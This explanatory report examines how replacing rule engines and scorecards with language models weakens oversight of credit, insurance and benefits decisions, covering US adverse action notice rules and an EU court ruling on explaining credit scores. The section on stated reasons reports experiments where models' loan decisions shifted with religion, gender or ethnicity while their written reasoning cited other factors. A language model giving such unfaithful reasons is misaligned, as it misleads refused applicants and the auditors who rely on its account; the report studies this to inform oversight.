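# What oversight is lost when language models replace rule engines in credit, claims and benefits decisions

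## How rule engines, scorecards and language models reach a decision

Banks, insurers and benefits agencies use software to decide, or to help staff decide, who gets a loan, which medical bills a policy covers and who qualifies for public support. For decades they have mostly used rule engines and scorecards. A rule engine applies written conditions to the recorded facts of a case. A scorecard is a statistical model that assigns points to each of an applicant's characteristics, adds them up and compares the total with a cutoff. In the 2020s some organisations began to hand part of the work to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce their answers as text, without a separate list of rules that people can read. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes a financial industry moving from older machine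 learning towards generative systems and agents, which are software that carries out multi-step tasks with some autonomy.

The choice of system affects oversight, which here means the ability of the person refused, an auditor, a court or the organisation itself to find out how a decision was made and correct it. Rule engines and scorecards leave records that a language model does not leave in the same form. Rule engines and scorecards also have weaknesses, several of which the people who built the early rule programs described in print forty years ago.

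### Rule-based software since the 1950s

The idea of writing law as logic predates rule engines. The American legal scholar Layman Allen argued in 1957 that symbolic logic could help people draft legal rules as well as apply them, and in the 1970s the TAXMAN project put parts of corporate tax law into executable form. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues at Imperial College London wrote the best-known program of this kind, translating most of a 1981 citizenship statute into Prolog, a programming language whose rules have the form "A if B and C". They describe the work in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986).

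The act's opening clause makes a baby born in the United Kingdom a citizen if either parent is a citizen or has settled there. The program represents this clause as a conclusion (the person acquires citizenship) and its conditions (place of birth, date of birth and a parent who qualifies). It answers a question by working backwards from the conclusion to the conditions. In the published example, a user asks whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program requests the facts required by its rules, such as the name of Peter's father. If the user types "why", the screen shows the rule that requires the fact. If the user types "how" after the program gives its verdict, the screen shows the rule behind the conclusion and the facts that satisfied each condition. A rule trace is a record of this kind, showing which rules the software applied to which facts in one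 decision, and with what result.

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. By December, a part with about 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory; the full program had about 500. The group never meant to turn it into a working system and tested it on only a limited number of cases. Like the act, the program did not define phrases such as "good character". It assumed that they applied and gave a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment by researchers who study computational law, adds that the program contained no court rulings and that a user might interpret a vague term differently from a court.

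*The Legal Applications of Logic Programming* (Tiscornia, 1995) describes the projects that followed, most of them European. Alongside them, developers built expert systems, which are rule engines whose rules encode specialists' knowledge. The developers have to get that knowledge from people who may never have put it into words. Sergot and colleagues thought this much harder than formalising a statute, whose rules are already written down. In early rule-based work, the Rand Corporation analysed personal injury claims, a task close to what insurers do.

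Governments came to treat such software as ordinary administrative equipment. An Australian advisory council published 27 principles for automated assistance in 2004. A guide for Australian agencies followed in 2007, and its current edition is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). Since 2020, public programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany have pursued "Rules as Code", which means encoding legislation in executable form while officials are still drafting it. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) trace this history from the 1986 program to the present in *Confidently Wrong*. Their company, Aethis, sells a rule engine, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

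### One application through three systems

Take an invented benefit. A household qualifies if its income is at most 1,800 a month and its savings are at most 3,000, but the savings limit does not apply if a household member is disabled. An applicant reports income of 1,500, savings of 4,000 and no disabled member. With I for income, S for savings and D for "a household member is disabled", the policy is:

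eligible if and only if I ≤ 1,800 and (S ≤ 3,000 or D)

A rule engine checks the parts in turn and can record each check.

| Step | Rule | Facts used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income is at most 1,800 | Income: 1,500 | Met |
| 2 | Savings are at most 3,000 | Savings: 4,000 | Not met |
| 3 | A disabled household member lifts the savings limit | Disabled member: no | Exception does not apply |
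| 4 | The savings condition holds if step 2 is met or step 3 applies | Results of steps 2 and 3 | Not met |
| 5 | The household is eligible if steps 1 and 4 are both met | Results of steps 1 and 4 | Refused |

A caseworker can also see from the trace what the applicant could change (the applicant's recourse) to get a different decision. If the applicant's savings were 1,000 lower, the claim would pass step 2 and succeed.

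Step 3 depends on a design choice about how to treat missing answers. Many rule programs treat whatever they cannot establish as false, so a blank answer about disability would lead to the same refusal as a "no". Sergot and colleagues ran into this problem with the provision for abandoned newborns, whom the act presumes to be citizens unless someone shows otherwise. A simple encoding treated the absence of any known parent as proof that no parent qualified, so it denied citizenship to the infants the provision protects. They worked around this by having the user supply the negative facts. In the benefits example, a reviewer can catch the problem if the trace separates "answered no" from "not answered", but not if it records only "exception does not apply".

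A benefits agency would not normally use a scorecard for a fixed legal test like this one, but the same facts illustrate how one works. Developers take past cases with a known outcome, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, estimate how strongly each characteristic is associated with that outcome, and convert the estimates into points. Suppose that an income between 1,200 and 1,800 earns 35 points, savings above 3,000 earn 10 and the absence of a disabled member earns none. The total of 45 is below the cutoff of 50, so the applicant fails. Anyone can repeat the sum, but explaining why savings earn 10 points rather than 15 requires the old cases and the statistical method. Points for one characteristic can also make up for a lack of points for another, so an applicant with a different income might pass with savings of 4,000 and no disabled member, which the written policy forbids.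 Scorecards therefore suit predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, better than decisions about entitlement.

Whether a scorecard counts as "AI" depends on the definition. The survey in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report by staff of the US insurance regulators' association, excluded deterministic scorecards, which always give the same score for the same inputs. But it included generalized linear models, a family of statistical methods that lenders commonly use to build scorecards.

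A language model handles the application as text. The agency sends it a prompt that holds instructions, the policy and the applicant's details. The model breaks this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes from billions of learned numbers, its weights, how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how far the pick may stray from the likeliest token. Developers write no savings rule into the weights, and an agency has no routine way to find the comparison of 4,000 with 3,000 inside them. What it has afterwards is this:

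| Record | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction to apply the policy and give a decision with a reason; the policy text; income 1,500, savings 4,000, no disabled member |
| Output | "Not eligible. Savings of 4,000 exceed the limit of 3,000, and no household member is disabled, so the exception does not apply." |
| Settings | Model name and version, temperature, maximum length of the answer, date and time |

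Present models get a case this small right, and their output reads much like the trace. But step 2 of the trace is the comparison that produced the refusal, while the model generated its sentence about savings in the same way as the words "Not eligible". That sentence could have been the same even if some other detail in the prompt had tipped the answer. This puts in doubt the stated reason's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the decision rather than just sounding plausible. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, which puts more text on file, but the faithfulness of that reasoning is also in doubt.

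Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, makes the general objection that an explanation constructed after the fact has no formal relationship to the process that produced the output. He argues that retrieval, in which software fetches the relevant policy passages and adds them to the prompt, does not solve this, because the model's use of those passages still leaves no record to inspect. His argument is conceptual, and he uses it to support his own alternative design. Much of the research behind the argument concerns separate tools that approximate a model from outside. A language model generates its own explanation, so the objection does not apply in exactly the same way, but there is still no guarantee that the explanation reflects how the model reached its output.

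An agency can keep far more than the three records above. An audit trail is all the records that let someone else check later how an organisation made a decision, and it may include a rule trace. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers the model version, the prompt template, the settings, any retrieval configuration, and who approved each change and why. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later tampering can be detected. According to the paper, such a trail gives "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". In its invented case, a bank's chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators can find in the log which version was live and under whose authority, but they still have to analyse the logs and interview staff to learn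 why the chatbot gave that advice.

### Five oversight functions

This report measures oversight by five things people need to be able to do with a decision system: inspect its rules before use, trace each decision, give the person affected the true reason, replay past decisions, and extend corrections made on appeal to similar cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks Australian agencies for all five in some form.

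Inspection is easiest when the rules follow the law closely. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to copy the structure of the statute, label each rule with the section it comes from, and keep the rules readable for people outside IT. A policy officer could check the five steps above in a minute. Several hundred interacting rules are much harder to check, and publishing them does not show whether the code applies them correctly, so the Ombudsman also calls for test cases with known outcomes. An inspector can see the characteristics in a scorecard and ask whether each belongs there, but needs the data to judge the points. With a language model, the policy text in the prompt is easier to read than any code, but there is no written record of how the model will apply it. Inspectors therefore have to rely on tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to try.

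Under the guide, software should automatically generate a trace, which is a record of the decision path drawn from the rules and their interaction with the facts, and prevent users from altering it. A rule engine can do this if its developers build the recording in. For a scorecard, the record is a list of points. For a language model, it is the prompt, the settings and the output, which show what went in and what came out.

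With a rule engine, the reason owed to the applicant follows from the trace: savings were 4,000, the limit was 3,000, and no exception applied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman does not accept a bare printout of the outcome as a statement of reasons, though a letter may leave out long calculations if the audit trail holds them. Lenders that use scorecards usually turn the points into reason codes, which are standard labels for grounds of refusal, such as "debt-to-income ratio". A language model writes the most readable letter of the three, but the agency is least able to vouch for the reason it gives.

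Replay means running a past case again with the same inputs and the same version of the system to check whether it reaches the same decision. Agencies need it for everyday work as well as for audits. If the savings limit rises from 3,000 to 5,000 next year, a late claim for this year still falls under the old limit, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman wants systems that can run old versions of their rules where the law calls for backdated decisions. To replay a decision by a rule engine or scorecard, an agency needs the stored facts and the stored version of the system. A language model's output, however, can differ between runs on identical input. A vendor can also change the model without changing its name, which Simpson and colleagues concluded had happened when test scores changed between March and April 2026.

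Suppose a tribunal rules that money set aside for next month's rent does not count as savings. With a rule engine, the agency changes one definition, searches the stored traces for every refusal that depended on step 2, and reruns those cases once it has the missing rent figures. With a scorecard, the agency can also rescore past cases if the corrected fact is on file. With a language model, staff can add a sentence to the prompt, but they have no index of past refusals that depended on the old reading. They must either search the written reasons, which may not reflect how the model reached its decisions, or rerun every case, and the new sentence may change answers in unrelated cases. However, a wrong rule in a rule engine causes an error in every case it applies to, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to have a plan for mass errors before they switch a system on.

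This section describes what each technology makes possible. An agency with a rule engine can still keep its rules secret, delete its traces or send letters that don't explain its decisions.

### Deciding, recommending, extracting

How much a language model weakens these functions depends on its role. A model makes the decision if its output takes effect without anyone's approval. It makes a recommendation if a person receives the output and then decides. It only extracts facts if it turns documents into entries for a person or another system to assess. The Commonwealth Ombudsman counts models in all three roles as automated systems, because automated fact-finding may influence the decisions that follow.

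In the example, a model used for extraction would read a scanned bank statement and enter "savings: 4,000", and the rule engine would then produce the trace as before. Reviewers can still inspect the rules and compare the entry with the statement. The risk is now that the model enters the wrong figure. If it misses a zero and enters 400, the engine wrongly approves the claim, and the trace is still complete and repeatable.

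A model that recommends would send a caseworker the paragraph in the output row. The caseworker really makes the decision only if they check the figures rather than just click "accept". Ojewale and colleagues describe a hospital scenario in which an assistant drafts notes for doctors, and the records they list as necessary for investigators include how often doctors accepted the drafts with minimal edits. An agency needs the equivalent figure for its caseworkers to know whether its model recommends or, in practice, decides.

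### Why organisations want to replace rule engines

The oldest complaint about rule engines is that they are hard to maintain. Sergot and colleagues found that once their program had hundreds of rules, even a minor change could be hard, and whether it required a small edit or a major restructuring was "largely a matter of luck". For example, when they discovered that the act lets a child become legitimate if the parents later marry, they had to attach a date to parenthood and revise every rule that mentioned a parent. Health insurers face this problem on a larger scale. *From 1,000-Page SOPs to AI Agents* (Pothula, 2026), a sales article for the analytics firm MathCo, describes procedure manuals that run to hundreds or thousands of pages, staff who recode each policy change by hand, and maintenance costs that compound. A vendor has an incentive to exaggerate the old system's faults, and the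 article gives no measured savings from the new one. But its account of how hard rules are to change matches that of Sergot and colleagues, academics who built their program for its own sake.

Evidence can also arrive as free text. The engine in the example needs a number for savings and a yes or no for disability, but applicants send bank statements, doctors' letters and explanations in their own words. Somebody has to convert these into fields before any rule can run. Language models do this kind of reading well, so it is a natural first use for them.

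Some policies are also hard to encode as rules. Statutes include tests such as whether a person is "fit and proper" or has a "reasonable excuse", and they deliberately give officials discretion so that decisions can suit unusual circumstances. The 1986 program represented a discretionary power of the Secretary of State with an extra rule that applied only if the minister had decided to use the power, so the minister still had to make the judgement. A language model will give an answer on "good character" if asked. This makes it attractive here, but doesn't show that an agency may lawfully use the answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to take legal advice before they automate any judgement of this kind.

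### How far replacement has gone

Published evidence that language models have fully replaced rule engines in regulated decisions is thin, and most known uses are partial. The most detailed figures come from an NAIC staff report, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), based on a survey of 93 US health insurers. Of the 76 that sell individual plans, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorisations, the insurer's consent before a treatment, and 9 to deny them. Twenty named determining benefit eligibility in claims. Other uses were closer to clerical work, such as extracting information from scanned clinical documents or checking whether a medical record was complete. These counts combine current use with plans and exploration, and they cover predictive models of every type, so the share that involves language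 models is unknown. The gap between 52 and 9 still suggests that insurers are much more willing to automate approvals than denials. One company told the NAIC that it forbids its medical providers to use AI for any denial, delay or reduction of covered services unless a qualified clinician reviews it.

Older British figures show the same pattern. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75 percent of firms used AI, and that foundation models, the broad class that includes language models, made up 17 percent of use cases. About 55 percent of use cases involved some automated decision-making but only 2 percent were fully autonomous, according to the news site The Stack, and most models served functions of low importance to the firm. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relies on this two-year-old survey, although the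 field changes quickly and the regulators are preparing a new one.

Even the sellers of these systems do not propose leaving decisions entirely to language models. Pothula promises agents that interpret policy instead of executing fixed rules, but describes the result as a hybrid in which people handle ambiguous cases, not as "lights-out adjudication". Aethis instead uses language models to write rules and a conventional engine to apply them. Simpson and colleagues report that in its pilot on UK immigration cases, the system prepares an eligibility assessment and a solicitor makes the decision.

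## The reasons owed to a refused borrower in the United States

American lenders have had to give refused applicants their reasons since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. The requirement has two purposes, according to the legislative history quoted in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and refused applicants can learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". A false reason defeats both purposes, so lenders have a legal duty to give the true one.

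### What a lender must send

Regulation B sets detailed rules for this duty. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit or worsens the terms, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. A lender that had enough information to decide cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason.

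The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone based on a scorecard may name only factors the scorecard scores, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the applicant lost the decisive points because of the age of their car, the notice has to say "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary does not set a number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

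The lender must name the factors behind a refusal but need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant. A notice may say "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short. An accurate notice can therefore tell the applicant little about what to do next.

Regulation B includes sample forms listing common reasons for refusing credit, and many lenders work from such checklists. Ticking the closest reason is not enough if the lender did not base its decision on it. Under Appendix C to the regulation, as reproduced by the website CustomsMobile, a lender that accepts references only from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would mislead an applicant who had good references from a finance company.

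The commentary also covers decisions by people, which it calls judgmental systems. The reasons for these decisions must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker reviewed. If a lender uses a scorecard and then a personal assessment, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band between pass and fail and the assessor then refuses the application, the notice must include reasons from both stages.

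The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate disclosure for credit decisions and some others, including insurance. A lender that relied on a credit report must say so. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The lender must still give the ECOA reasons for its decision, because these factors explain only the score.

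Lenders must generally keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months after notifying the applicant. That preserves the inputs needed for replay.

### Turning points into reasons

An invented scorecard has four factors and a cutoff of 150. The factors include delinquencies (late or missed payments), card utilisation (the share of the applicant's card limits in use) and recent inquiries (other lenders' checks of the credit file). The applicant scores 115, so the lender refuses the application.

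| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the cutoff | Shortfall | Maximum points | Points below maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquencies | 30 | 50 | 20 | 75 | 45 |
| Card utilisation | 20 | 35 | 15 | 60 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 30 | None | 50 | 10 |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 35 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Total | 115 | 150 | | 225 | |

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. Here the applicant falls short on delinquencies by 20 points, utilisation by 15 and inquiries by 10, so those are the reasons, in that order. Length of history is not a reason because the applicant has 10 points more than the average on that factor. The three shortfalls, less that surplus, equal the 35 points the applicant was missing.

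A simpler method, which needs no data on other applicants, subtracts the applicant's points from the maximum for each factor. In the example, it ranks the same three factors first, in the same order, but puts length of credit history fourth, at 10 points below the maximum. A lender that gives four reasons on its form would tell this applicant that length of credit history was a principal reason for refusal, although it was the applicant's strongest factor relative to people who passed.

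The result also depends on the maximum the designers set for each scale. Suppose the longest credit histories earned 90 points instead of 50, and everything else stayed the same. The applicant would be 50 points below the maximum, and length of history would be first on the list.

The commentary does not mention the points-below-maximum method. It allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, so a lender using points-below-maximum would have to check its results against one of those two. In the example, a notice with three reasons would pass that check, but one with four probably would not.

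The other accepted method compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, and it can produce different reasons. If all applicants averaged 45 points on length of history, this applicant's 40 would count as a shortfall, and length of history could appear in the notice. So even a scorecard does not yield a single correct list of reasons, but anyone with the points and the averages can recompute the list and see which comparison the lender made.

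### What could count as a language model's reason

The commentary has no paragraph covering a lender that instead gives the same credit file to a large language model as text and asks it to approve or refuse. Its rules on scoring are written for a fixed list of scored factors, and its rules on judgment are written for a person who reviewed the record. The lender must still describe the factors "actually considered or scored", but this is harder because the model processes everything in the text, which may include the applicant's name, spelling and tone, and the lender has no list of the parts that affected the decision.

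A lender could look for the reason for a refusal in three places. The easiest is the model's own written explanation, though it may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

An attribution method instead divides responsibility for a result among the inputs. The result must be a number, but a language model answers in words. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), which tested mortgage decisions, obtained a number by restricting the model's answers to "A" for approval and "B" for denial. The letter with the higher raw score, or logit, was the decision, and the difference between the two scores was the decision's strength. A lender could use that difference to measure how much each input mattered.

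The third option is to change one input and run the application again. If the model approves the application once the lender removes the late payments from the file, those payments made a difference to the refusal. This matches what many people mean by a reason, and the test requires no access to the model's internals.

These approaches can give different answers even for much simpler models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) works through an example based on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices. The procedure starts from the profile of an approved applicant and swaps in the refused applicant's values one factor at a time, recording how much each swap raises the predicted risk. The effect of a swap can depend on the swaps made before it, so the procedure averages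 each factor's effect over every possible order. These averages are called Shapley values.

In the example, a short credit history and high card utilisation together raise the risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Delinquencies add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The units are log-odds, a scale for probabilities on which separate effects add up. The short history adds 4 in the half of the orders where it comes after the high utilisation and nothing in the rest, so its average is 2. The average for utilisation is also 2, for the same reason.

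| Factor | Share under the attribution method | Fall in risk if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquencies | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If a notice had room for two reasons, the attribution method would produce delinquencies and inquiries, while the single-change test would produce credit history and utilisation. Both lists describe the same model accurately, but they have no reasons in common. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's card balance, the notice based on attribution would give the applicant no reason to check it. Yet correcting the balance would lower the estimated risk more than correcting either factor in that notice.

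The single-change test fails in the opposite situation. Suppose a model imposes the same penalty for late payments, high utilisation or both, and an applicant has both. Removing either one leaves the penalty in place, so by this test neither mattered.

Standard measures of faithfulness disagree for similar reasons. Let s(x) be the strength of the model's support for refusing the full application x. Shanklin and colleagues compare, among others, these two measures:

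- Sufficiency is s(x) minus the score when only the stated reasons remain in the application. A good explanation makes it small, because the stated reasons are enough to produce the refusal.
- Comprehensiveness is s(x) minus the score when the stated reasons are gone and everything else remains. A good explanation makes it large, because the refusal depended on them.

In the either-or case, a notice that names only late payments scores high on sufficiency and low on comprehensiveness. A lender free to choose the measure after seeing the results could often pick one on which its notices score well.

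Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is simply mistaken. Requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't determine what it should explain, which depends on the purpose of the notice. They think the purpose of an adverse action notice partly determines the right comparison. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused rather than approved, so the comparison should be with someone near the approval line, as in the first method in the CFPB's commentary. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor. The same argument counts against measuring from the maximum, because the lender doesn't require a perfect borrower. How to treat factors that act together remains unsettled, because dividing their joint effect between them avoids counting it twice but can hide the correction that would help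 the applicant most.

That analysis concerns models that score a known set of factors. With a language model, nobody can list all the factors in advance, so the requirement to leave out no principal reason becomes the hardest to meet. A lender can test whether late payments mattered, but to show that nothing else was a principal reason, it would have to test everything else in the text given to the model.

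### Whether stated reasons match what moved the decision

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, which looked for such omissions. Seven language models acted as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and wrote out their reasoning. Another model read 30 of the applications and suggested attributes that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. For each attribute, the software produced two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that attribute, and gave both to the model under test.

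The researchers then counted the pairs in which the decision changed. If an attribute had no effect, chance should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so they tested for an imbalance. They reported an attribute as an unstated influence only if the imbalance was statistically significant and the model's reasoning cited the attribute as a reason for the decision in at most 30 percent of the pairs that changed.

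| Version that models approved more often | Models affected | Difference in approval rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Five of the seven | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| More proficient English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| More formal tone | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority ethnicity, or a name suggesting it | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
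| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

In one pair of applications with identical financial details, a single sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model's reasoning never mentioned religion. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the refusal, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. A lender that copied the refusal into a notice would have written "debt-to-income ratio", an ordinary reason code that no reader would question. ECOA forbids lenders from basing credit decisions on religion, and Congress introduced the notices partly to deter such decisions.

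The effects are small, and for most applicants the attribute made no difference to the outcome. Arcuschin and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because their statistical thresholds discard borderline effects. But a model wrote the altered applications, and it may have changed more than the intended attribute. An imperfect quality check removed 42 percent of the candidate attributes for this reason. The applications were synthetic, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a lender would find today. The study still shows that a model's reasoning about a loan can be fluent and plausible without revealing an influence that can be detected by varying the input.

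More reasoning did not obviously help. The researchers found as many unstated influences in QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, as in a related model without that training. Grok 4.1 Fast's loan reasoning often mentioned applicants' demographics and added that they were "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The check generally counted such mentions as disclosure, though they do not establish whether the attribute affected the decision.

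The experiment shows that religion shifted a model's approvals on average, but a lender's notice must explain one applicant's refusal. The experiment does not show which applicants lost a loan because of religion, since each version of an application got only one response and some decisions would have changed by chance. To write one applicant's notice, a lender would have to rerun that application many times. Altering each of twelve candidate factors in turn, with twenty runs per altered version, would take 240 extra runs for one letter.

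*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) studied immigration decisions with older GPT models. The models' interview answers were that gender should not influence such decisions, but their choices between applicants slightly favored women. This is weaker evidence about faithfulness than the loan experiment, because it compares decisions with a general principle instead of an explanation of a particular decision, but its result is consistent with that experiment's.

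### The comparison with human underwriters

A defender of language models can reply that people are no better at giving the real reasons for a refusal. An underwriter who dislikes an applicant's accent can write "insufficient income", and may even believe it. For judgmental decisions, Regulation B has always depended on lenders reporting honestly which factors their staff reviewed. Shanklin and colleagues note that unless explanations must be faithful, a creditor could give an innocuous reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic. The preference for women in *Digital Gatekeepers* also resembled the one found in human decisions.

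The reply is sound where the model replaces an underwriter. The model is easier to test, because a lender can give it thousands of paired applications that differ in one sentence, whereas an underwriter who saw the same file twice would remember it. However, its explanations are harder to check. A court can question an underwriter about a particular file and compare the answer with notes and emails from the time, but asking the model again only produces another generated explanation. A lender that replaces two hundred underwriters with one model also applies any tendencies the model has to every applicant.

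But many consumer lenders would be replacing a scorecard rather than human underwriters. The reasons in the old notice came from arithmetic that anyone with the points could repeat, and the failings of human underwriters don't make up for losing that. The same loss occurs when a lender keeps its scorecard and adds a language model as a second stage. By the logic of the commentary on combined systems, the reasons for a second-stage refusal must come from that stage, so the lender could not reuse the scorecard's reason codes.

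### Guidance that came and went

The CFPB's advice on complex models has changed more than the law has. An early blog post, summarised in Consumer Compliance Outlook, stressed the flexibility lenders had. They did not have to explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness, and they could give reasons that are not on the sample forms. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB instead stressed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to rely on the checklist in the sample forms where its entries did not match their real reasons.

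On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars as part of a wider withdrawal of guidance. Lenders and consumers lost a plain official statement about algorithms, but the circulars had only interpreted rules that remain in force. The requirement to describe the factors actually used is in the commentary, and the warning against simply choosing the closest reason on the sample form is in Appendix C. Neither makes an exception for a model that the lender cannot explain. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a 2026 rule removing Regulation B's test for discriminatory effects also left the notice requirements unchanged.

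### Colorado's additional notice

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require an organisation that lets automated technology materially influence a decision on credit or public benefits to explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The duty comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. The act also covers insurance, but treats insurers subject to a separate Colorado statute as compliant. The person affected can ask for the system's name and version, have wrong data corrected and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", get a review by someone with authority to change the decision. These duties apply to scorecards as well as language models. The act does not expressly require the notice to give principal reasons, but under draft rules published in August 2026, according to the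 law firm Ogletree Deakins, an organisation that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would not comply. A federal adverse action notice satisfies the Colorado act only if it contains everything the act requires, and the consumer lenders' association AFSA (2026) considers it least burdensome to send a separate Colorado disclosure alongside. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and he must adopt final rules by the day the act takes effect. At a hearing on a revised draft on 26 October, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

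## The explanation owed to a refused customer in the European Union

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law, so it reaches well beyond lending. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in a dispute over a phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

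### A refused phone contract in Austria

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) began when an Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the check. The agency challenged the order, arguing that the logic was a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court ruled against it. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, but the court found that this did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score.

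CK had a final judgment but still no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing new. CK sued again, and this time the Vienna administrative court saw clear signs that the agency's account was untrue. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, but the profile used to refuse her the contract had led to the opposite conclusion. The agency seemed to have explained a different calculation.

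The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what a proper answer would contain. The expert said the agency would have to give CK the personal data it used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

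### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it is required even when the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court derived this from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest automated decisions, and a formula they cannot follow does not help them do that.

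The court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation as sufficiently transparent and intelligible, one that told CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. It also held that, if the two results really differed, the agency had to explain why.

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself, but the CJEU did not spell out such a right. CK can check her personal data for errors under another part of Article 15, but the formula may be a trade secret and the comparison scores belong to other people. A company that objects to disclosure on either ground must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The customer must not be refused all information. An Austrian provision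 that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The consumer-law commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls this a first step, because customers still have no direct right to see how an agency weights their data. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the right to information on credit scoring.

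The arrangement works well for a scorecard. The customer gets a readable account, and an official with the points table can check that account by recomputing the score. An official who obtains a language model's weights can run the model but cannot read a lending rule in them. A lender that rents the model from a vendor does not have the weights to hand over.

### When a score is already a decision

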